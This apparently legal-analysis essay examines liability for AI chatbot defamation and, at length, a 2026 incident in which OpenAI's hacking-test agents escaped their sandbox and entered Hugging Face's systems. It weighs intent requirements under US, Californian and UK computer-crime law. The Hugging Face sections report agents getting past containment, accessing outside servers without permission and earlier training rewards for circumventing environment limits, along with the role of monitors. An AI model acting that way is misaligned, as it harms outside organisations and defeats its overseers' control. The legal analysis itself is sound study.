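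Adams's ruling may still be defensible as procedure. Google holds the training instructions, the filters and the internal emails, and a plaintiff who needs that evidence can't be expected to have it before he sues. Sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's error logs in much the same way. But a chatbot's confession shouldn't, as a general rule, give plaintiffs access to a company's files, because almost anyone could obtain one with little effort. Starbuck's letters were a better reason to let the case continue, and they probably would have been enough by themselves.

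### Knowledge at release and knowledge after a complaint

Walters relied on what OpenAI knew when it released ChatGPT, whereas Starbuck relies mostly on what Google learned afterwards. The later knowledge is much more useful to a public figure who sues.

Suppose a developer's tests find that 2% of its chatbot's statements about real people are false. The developer knows that errors will happen, but it has reason to think that any one statement is 98% likely to be true, so it would not consider that statement "probably false". Then a man's lawyer complains that the chatbot gives him a criminal conviction whenever someone asks about his past. An engineer asks the question 50 times and gets the false conviction 40 times. She now knows, before the chatbot generates its next answer to that question, that the answer has about an 80% chance of being false. If the people responsible know this and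 leave the chatbot running unchanged, a court should probably not need them to know anything more.

A developer could acquire the same knowledge before release if its tests were narrow enough. It might find, for instance, that most of the criminal accusations its chatbot makes without citing a source are invented. As with the programmer's knowledge in *Quoine*, making liability depend on what the developer knew could reward a company for not testing. The Supreme Court has partly removed that incentive by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice, but an ordinary failure to investigate is not enough to prove it.

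Volokh had argued for liability after notice in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). Once a company learns that its model is producing a particular falsehood about someone, it can filter the falsehood out. If it does nothing, it can fairly be said to know what it is publishing. Volokh applied the same reasoning to Starbuck's allegations, stressing that Google the company, not the AI, must have the knowledge. He also supported negligent-design claims by private individuals who suffer real losses. A developer might be careless, for example, if it never checked whether its model's quotations are real.

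According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, the New York University clinic similarly proposed in *Walters* that plaintiffs identify a reasonable alternative design, as they often must in product liability cases. This would address Cason's worry about strict liability, since a developer would not be negligent merely for knowing that its model makes mistakes. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, seems better placed to bring such a claim than Walters was. It says customers left after a Google AI summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

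### What a company can do with a complaint

Filters are cruder than one would expect from the argument for notice. In 2023 a technologist named Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because Bing had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. A filter that stopped Bing from connecting the name with terrorism would have protected the technologist, but it would also have suppressed the truth about the terrorist. A better filter would have to work out which Battle the user meant, which Bing had failed to do.

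Complaints can also be false. A politician who took a bribe may write to every AI company denying it. The actual malice rule protects a company that investigates and honestly believes the accusation, but blocking the politician's name costs far less than investigating, so companies would probably block too much. That is a good reason to require complaints to be specific and include some evidence, but it doesn't justify letting companies ignore complaints altogether.

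The harder problem is that chatbots vary their falsehoods. If Starbuck's letters mentioned the claim about the Capitol riot, he has a fairly good argument about the four outputs that repeated it. The story about the shooting appeared two months after the second letter and may have been new. Google could say that nobody can know a story is false before seeing it. Starbuck could answer that after so many invented crimes, Google's staff knew that any crime the system attributed to him was probably invented. In negligence, foreseeing the general kind of harm is usually enough, as in *Hughes*. Actual malice is more demanding, so a court may well want the later falsehood to match the complaint more closely.

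Two days is very little time to retrain a model, though it may be enough to add a filter. The October outputs are therefore better evidence that Google ignored the letters than the five outputs from 14 August, provided that the letters covered similar statements.

Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists as one possible defence that what the user typed helped produce the chatbot's output. This defence looks strong against someone who sues after coaxing a chatbot into insulting him, but much weaker if a stranger asked an ordinary question, as Starbuck says happened when a woman in a mothers' group looked him up.

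A newer case may test some of these points sooner. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The system may have confused him with the prisoner he informed on. In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of the suit go ahead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene amended his complaint on 14 October to allege that the false statements continued into late September, long after he had told Google about them. Google had not yet responded.

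### The injunction in Munich

Two German publishers obtained a remedy in 2026 without having to prove what anyone at Google knew. When people searched for Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", an AI Overview stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, the overview described subscription traps and content that paying customers could not access. One of its sources was a law firm's warning about a different company, according to the Australian university UTS (2026).

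The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but the summary stayed up. Google told the Munich Regional Court that the content was not its own. Search engines have some protection when they link to other people's pages, but the court held that the overviews did more than list links, ASIS International reported. The court issued a temporary injunction ordering Google to remove the statements or pay a fine.

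German law generally requires proof of fault for damages, but not for an injunction against a false and damaging statement. The publishers therefore did not need the letter to prove anyone's state of mind, and Google could not defend itself by showing that nobody had written or expected the summary. Because of the First Amendment, American courts are much more reluctant to order a defendant to stop publishing something, especially before a trial. Starbuck therefore mainly has to seek damages, and to get them he must find the people at Google who knew about the false statements.

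## The Hugging Face intrusion and laws that require intent

Starbuck has to find people at Google who knew what its AI was writing about him. Computer-crime laws raise a similar problem when an AI system breaks into someone's computers, because most punish only a person who meant to break in or knew about it.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The test was meant to keep them off the internet, but agents running on the models got online and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without permission. They obtained some private data, apparently while looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. OpenAI's longer account that August, *The Hugging Face incident and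 the road ahead* (2026), treats the episode as evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

As far as anyone knows, that description is accurate. OpenAI's staff had set the agents a hacking exercise, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or wanted the agents to go there. The specification claim and the intent claim are therefore both false for the intrusion, although the causal claim is true, as usual.

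### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop people from using its models to hack. It had a decent reason, since a model that keeps refusing can't show the most it can do. But OpenAI also didn't run the monitors it had built to check the reasoning text its models generate as they work. This omission is harder to excuse, because a monitor that alerts staff doesn't limit what a model can show. The company later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later evaluation, models could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software.

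The intrusion also followed several warnings. In late May one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed the hacking tests, but the leaders dealing with the outage did not understand how significant the agents' activity was.

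In some training runs, models had received rewards after getting around the limits of their environment, for instance by copying an answer they were supposed to work out. OpenAI thinks this may have reinforced the habit of getting around limits. It had not intended to teach that habit, just as it had not intended to teach GPT-4o to flatter people.

OpenAI also found out late. It says its own monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July and that staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In either version, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the break-in while it was happening. This ignorance makes the company look careless but helps it under any law that requires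 knowledge.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue*, a Ballard Spahr legal alert, that Anthropic checked its test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had also entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake that left some tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access to it.

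### Intentional access and reckless damage

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal statute from 1986. Its provisions require different combinations of mental states, as do the hacking laws of California and the United Kingdom.

| Provision | What the defendant must have intended or known | What needs less |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | intended to access the computer without authorisation | nothing relevant |
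| CFAA, damage by sending code | knowingly sent the code or command and intended the damage | nothing relevant |
| CFAA, reckless damage | intended the unauthorised access | recklessness is enough for the damage |
| CFAA, damage and loss | intended the unauthorised access | no mental element for the damage |
| California Penal Code section 502 | knowingly accessed a computer, or caused access to it, without permission | nothing relevant |
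| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | intended to secure access and knew it was unauthorised | nothing relevant |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | knew that the act was unauthorised | recklessness is enough for impairing the computer |

Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could plausibly use the reckless damage provision. They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the outside world. That could well be reckless in the ordinary sense, but in this provision the word "recklessly" applies to the damage. A prosecutor would first have to prove that somebody *intended* the unauthorised access, not just that they were careless about it.

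The next problem is whose intention counts. An American company can be guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an employee, and the CFAA applies to people and organisations. Someone who commits a crime through an innocent agent, such as a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel, is as guilty as if he had done it himself, but federal law requires him to have caused the act wilfully. A prosecutor would therefore need to find someone at OpenAI who meant the agents to enter another company's computers. Nothing public suggests that the engineers who designed the test, the staff on call in June or the leaders who restarted the test in July meant this.

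Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* reached much the same conclusion in July. It argued that the models had plainly sought access on purpose, but that OpenAI and its staff had a very good case against criminal responsibility. OpenAI had tried to contain the models, and removing safeguards is standard in such tests, much as engineers deliberately crash cars. The comparison was more convincing before OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings, because a carmaker that had twice seen test cars leave the track would have to explain why it sent out another without assigning anyone to watch it.

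In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order may affect which cases prosecutors bring, but it can't change what they have to prove.

The CFAA also lets victims sue, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could rely on recklessness or foreseeability. But a victim must still show that somebody violated the statute, which again raises the question of intentional access. The section that allows these suits also bars claims for negligent software design, which may be the most natural description of what went wrong at OpenAI.

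### United States v. Morris

The closest case is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet in November 1988 to show how poor its security was. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, so each copy checked whether a machine was already running another before installing itself. An administrator could have kept the program out by faking a "yes", so Morris had it copy itself one time in seven even when the answer was "yes". He badly underestimated how often the copies would check. A machine that received 70 of these checks would end up with about ten extra copies. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed.

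Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that, under the CFAA as it then stood, they only had to prove he intended the unauthorised access. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Morris's program was rule-based, and he had written the one-in-seven rule, so the specification claim was true. He intended the access but not the crashes, so the intent claim was true only of the access, which was enough to convict him. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, nobody intended the unauthorised access.

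Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* because Morris's program went on doing damage without further direction from him. Under that case, a person who deliberately sends a program into other people's computers can't escape blame by pointing out that it chose the individual machines. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 case in which a court let a claim go ahead over a remote software update that had accidentally damaged a car's system. But Porsche and Morris had both sent out their software on purpose, whereas OpenAI had put up a barrier to keep its agents in.

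A closer comparison would be a student who keeps a self-copying program on a laboratory computer that she believes is disconnected, and who misses signs that it is getting out. *Morris* doesn't settle whether she is guilty. If she realised it was getting out and kept it running to see how far it would go, her position would be much more like Morris's.

### "Knowingly" in California

Section 502 of the California Penal Code looks easier to apply. It covers a person who "causes" access, so it doesn't matter that nobody at OpenAI typed the commands. It also requires knowledge rather than intention. According to the legal publication Just Security, acting knowingly in American criminal law generally means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, even if one doesn't know that it is illegal. California's code defines "knowingly" in much the same way.

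The relevant fact is that the agents were entering somebody's computers without permission. The team that saw agents on the internet in May knew something close to this, but visiting a website is usually legal. The staff on call in June knew about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own network. The leaders in July knew about an outage and some security holes.

A court could try combining these pieces of knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, because otherwise a company could avoid knowledge by dividing it among departments. Other courts have been wary of the idea, and *Sullivan* set a stricter rule for defamation. Even if a Californian court followed *Bank of New England*, the combined knowledge might not be enough. OpenAI's staff collectively knew that agents had repeatedly got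 out and that more tests were about to start. They had good reason to worry that an agent would enter another company's servers, but it doesn't follow that they knew one would.

A developer probably wouldn't have to know the victim's name. A man who fires into a crowd can't defend himself by saying that he didn't know who he would hit. The harder question is how certain a developer has to be that there will be *some* victim. Suppose a company plans 5,000 test runs and calculates that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a break-in. It can be 99.9% confident that any particular run will be harmless, but the chance that at least one ends in a break-in is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%.

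Lawyers often treat a person who is practically certain of a result as knowing that it will happen. By that reasoning, this company seems to know that it will break into somebody's computers, but courts have generally not reasoned this way. The builder of a long railway tunnel may be almost sure that some worker will die, yet nobody charges him with murder when one does, partly because tunnels are useful and a decent builder takes precautions. A company that had calculated the 99.3% and still left its monitors off would have a much weaker excuse, though "reckless" would probably describe it better than "knowing". There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI made such a calculation.

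### The Computer Misuse Act

British law is stricter about intention, but more flexible in that the intention need not be directed at any particular computer. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if he causes a computer to perform any function, intends to secure access to a program or data, and knows that the access is unauthorised. A British prosecutor would have to show that whoever started the test intended the agents to get in somewhere they weren't allowed, but not that anyone had Hugging Face in mind.

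*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds no sign of that intention in OpenAI's account. It identifies a possible gap in the law, because the Act may not cover someone who recklessly or negligently releases a system that could do serious harm.

That is slightly too simple, since section 3 of the Act does cover recklessness. A person can be guilty of an unauthorised act if he was merely reckless about whether it would impair a computer. But he must also have known that the act was unauthorised, and OpenAI's employees were entitled to start a test on OpenAI's own machines. So the gap is real, and it is in roughly the same place as the one in the CFAA. It may be wider for large companies, because English courts have traditionally convicted a company of this sort of crime only if someone very senior had the guilty mind.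 The people who dealt with OpenAI's alerts in June were presumably not that senior. (All this is hypothetical, because a British court would also need some link between the offence and the UK.)

Mishcon de Reya adds that the next company will find it harder to plead ignorance. That is true where a law requires proof of carelessness, but less true where it requires proof of intent, because a laboratory that has read every report about the Hugging Face intrusion may still not intend its agents to escape.

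### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

On 29 September 2026, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused access to them, in breach of section 502. LASST says about 700 agents were involved. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives a detailed account.

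Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but it has not sued, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for that. Under Section 502, the private right to sue belongs to the computer's owner or lessee, so LASST used California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims based on breaches of other laws. LASST had to show a loss of its own, so it said its staff had diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports this kind of argument. The court accepted that an organisation can sue under this law if it diverts staff time to deal with an unfair practice, as long as the work isn't just preparation for the lawsuit.

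The complaint claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. Some of the evidence is about OpenAI's staff, including the decision to resume testing in July. Other evidence comes from the agents' reasoning text, which, according to an independent report, shows that some of them recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical".

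That text is poor evidence of what *OpenAI* knew, because the monitors that would have flagged it weren't running and there is no sign that any employee read it in time. If an engineer had seen it on 10 July and let the test continue, LASST would have a much better case. A company that doesn't monitor its agents is therefore safer under section 502 than one that monitors them and reacts slowly, unless a court decides that the company deliberately avoided finding out.

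OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion "a serious incident" but said the suit was "completely without merit". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, notes that LASST wants only a court order, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. Section 502 already says nearly the same thing, and judges are often reluctant to order a defendant simply to obey the law. The order also repeats the word "knowingly", which causes LASST so much difficulty. If OpenAI's agents escaped again by accident, the company could say that it hadn't knowingly done anything and so hadn't broken the order. An order to run monitors on every hacking test would be much easier to enforce.

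### What a ban on one defence can do

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the sort of case the legislators had in mind, and the section helps LASST to some extent. Without it, OpenAI might have argued that the agents' choices came between the company's test and the break-in, and that OpenAI therefore didn't "cause" the access.

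But a defence is different from a missing element. A defendant raises a defence to defeat a claim that the plaintiff may otherwise have proved. Knowledge is part of the claim itself, so LASST has to prove it even if OpenAI's lawyers say nothing. The lawyers can also argue that no employee knew what the agents were doing, without mentioning autonomy. The judge can't treat that as the forbidden argument without ignoring the word "knowingly" in section 502, and the legislators who passed the ban gave no sign that they wanted to change the Penal Code.

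LASST could answer that the ban is pointless if a company can use the same facts in a different defense. That objection has some merit, because OpenAI's staff lacked knowledge partly because the agents were acting autonomously. But the ban still matters in negligence and product liability cases, which don't require proof of knowledge. The Delaware draft on AI companies goes further and would have courts presume what an AI agent knows and intends, which California's legislators could have required but didn't.

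The wording may also cause trouble for LASST because the ban concerns AI that allegedly caused harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's own harm is the time its staff spent on briefings. OpenAI could argue that the staff's decision to hold the briefings caused that harm. The ban would fit a claim by Hugging Face much better. Hugging Face could sue for negligence under California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee set out that rule when it analysed the bill. Hugging Face might still have trouble recovering everything it spent on investigators and repairs, because California courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss.

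### California's own suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November, choosing claims that depend much less on anyone's state of mind. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. A statement can be misleading under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive people, whether or not the company meant it to. As in the other states' suits over ChatGPT, the lawyers can simply compare what OpenAI said with what it did.

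Nuisance may require somewhat more. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. The companies could be liable without knowing which children would be harmed. If a court follows the same approach here, the state will need evidence that OpenAI knew its tests were hazardous, which is far easier to find than evidence that it knew about the danger to Hugging Face in particular. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

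Bonta's lawyers write that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and in the next paragraph that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". Both claims can be true. As in *Hughes*, a company can foresee the general kind of harm without foreseeing the particular accident, and knowing that a model is unpredictable is a reason to contain it better. The complaint is weaker when it refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", because that phrase suggests the company intended the attack, while the state's own theory is that OpenAI was dangerously careless.

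California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay fines of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total depends on how the judge counts violations. Eighty incidents would bring fines of at most $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If the judge counted a separate violation for each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

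Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic did have a similar problem, and Axios mentions one at Meta too. But as a legal argument, the reply may hurt OpenAI more than it helps, because if every major laboratory had identified the danger, a reasonable laboratory would have expected it.

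### Treating goal-seeking as intent

Some scholars would deal with the problem of missing intent by attributing intent to the machine. According to Above the Law's summary, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue in a Stanford white paper that the law should define intent by how a system functions rather than by deep facts about its nature. (Nay is also the entrepreneur promoting Delaware's AI companies.) A court wouldn't need to decide whether an agent has experiences or wants things as a person does. It could look at whether the agent chose its actions because they led towards a goal, and whether it tried another way when something blocked the first.

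By that standard, the agents probably intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. They kept working towards access over several days, and one of them generated text describing its action as "arguably unauthorized". A great advantage of this approach is that it relies on evidence that exists, since logs record what each agent did and in what order.

The logs may be less reliable than they look. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did a sum didn't match the method it had used, and an agent's reasoning text may be misleading in the same way. The agents at OpenAI also produced conflicting text, with some calling the activity clearly unethical and taking no part. A court would therefore have to decide whether 700 agents running on much the same stored values had one intention or several hundred.

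The approach could also produce strange results when applied to Anthropic's tests. The models were told that they had no internet access. A model told this has some reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise, so under a functional test it arguably did not know that its access was unauthorised. OpenAI's agents had better information and would be guiltier. A laboratory could then reduce its liability by giving its models false information, which would be especially odd when the false information was part of the mistake.

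Even if an agent has functional intent, a court would still need a basis for attributing that intent to the company. One precedent is a 1972 case in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent at one of its hotels had threatened a supplier, although the company had told him not to. Gervais and Nay's approach could extend that rule from employees to software, so that OpenAI would be liable for agents that ignored its limits. But the Hilton employee was a person who could have obeyed and could have gone to prison himself. If the agent were software, the company's conviction would rest entirely on a state of mind that no human being had.

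American prosecutors could not rely on a mandatory presumption of intent, although it would be simpler. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts, because that could relieve the prosecution of proving intent. Functional intent therefore seems more promising in civil cases than in criminal ones.

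### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, start from the opposite position, that current AI systems have no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they argue that laws based on intention could therefore shield the people who use these systems from liability. They want courts to apply objective standards instead, such as whether the people who designed and used the system took reasonable care to reduce its risks. They also think that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

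That last principle is persuasive here. If OpenAI had hired 700 people to practise hacking and some of them had broken into Hugging Face, it would have been easy to identify people with criminal intent. Under the objective standard, a jury could also use the evidence about warnings and monitors to decide whether a reasonable laboratory would have restarted the test in July without monitoring. It wouldn't have to decide what an agent's reasoning text means.

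Criminal lawyers will object that this turns a crime of intent into a crime of carelessness. People can go to prison under the CFAA, and most legal systems hesitate to imprison anyone for carelessness unless someone dies or nearly dies. The CFAA is also already notoriously broad. Above the Law cites the case of Aaron Swartz, a programmer who faced 13 felony counts for downloading academic articles in bulk. If a student asks an AI agent to collect some council records and it opens a folder the council meant to keep private, she is safe under a law that requires intent, but under an objective standard she might have to persuade a jury that her instructions were reasonable.

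So the proposal works much better for civil claims against companies. Its familiar weakness there is that a few companies largely set the standard of care. OpenAI removed safeguards as other laboratories did, and a jury would have few examples of anyone doing better. The answer may be to judge the company by what it already had available. OpenAI was already running a monitor on many of its other systems, so it didn't need to invent one.

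### Strict liability for grave harm

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor and former computer crime prosecutor, favours strict liability where the harm is grave. Courts already apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives. A company that blasts must pay for the houses it damages even if it took every precaution, because blasting is dangerous even when done carefully. Under such a rule, nobody would have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew or what its agents intended.

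Strict liability also affects whether a laboratory runs a test at all. Suppose a laboratory takes every sensible precaution, but a hacking test still has a 1% chance of doing $50 million of damage to outsiders, so the expected damage is $500,000. If the test is worth $300,000 to the laboratory, it will run the test under a negligence rule, because it has been careful and won't have to pay for any damage. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so it won't run the test.

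But the laboratory may not be counting all the benefits. People who defend other computers get warning from tests of hacking ability, and developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If this test is worth a further $2 million to the public, strict liability stops a test that should go ahead. A government could pay for part of such tests or run them itself, though that would take more than a liability rule.

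The harm threshold for strict liability is also a problem. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The breach was serious, but nobody was hurt, and a court might well decide that the harm was not grave. Strict liability would then not help Hugging Face. A low threshold would cover more such cases, but it would also make a small developer liable for every minor mishap. With any threshold, two laboratories that took the same risk could owe very different amounts because one happened to cause less harm.

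### The federal bills

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a liability bill in 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan proposed another, the CLAIM Act. For a victim like Hugging Face, the most important question about any such law is whether the plaintiff must prove that somebody at the company knew. A federal claim that included the word "knowingly" would add little to section 502. If the law omits the word, developers can object that they may have to pay for conduct they neither chose nor noticed. That objection is stronger for a small firm that publishes a free model than for a company that restarted a test after several warnings.

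Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law would replace state laws. If the law replaced them, AI companies would no longer face different rules in every state, but California might lose section 1714.46 and the claims in Bonta's suit. If it didn't, companies would have to follow federal rules on top of the state rules they already complain about.

Neither bill could make OpenAI guilty of a crime for what happened in July, since the Constitution forbids Congress from punishing conduct that was not a crime at the time. Congress can sometimes create civil liability for past events, but courts require Congress to state this clearly in the law.
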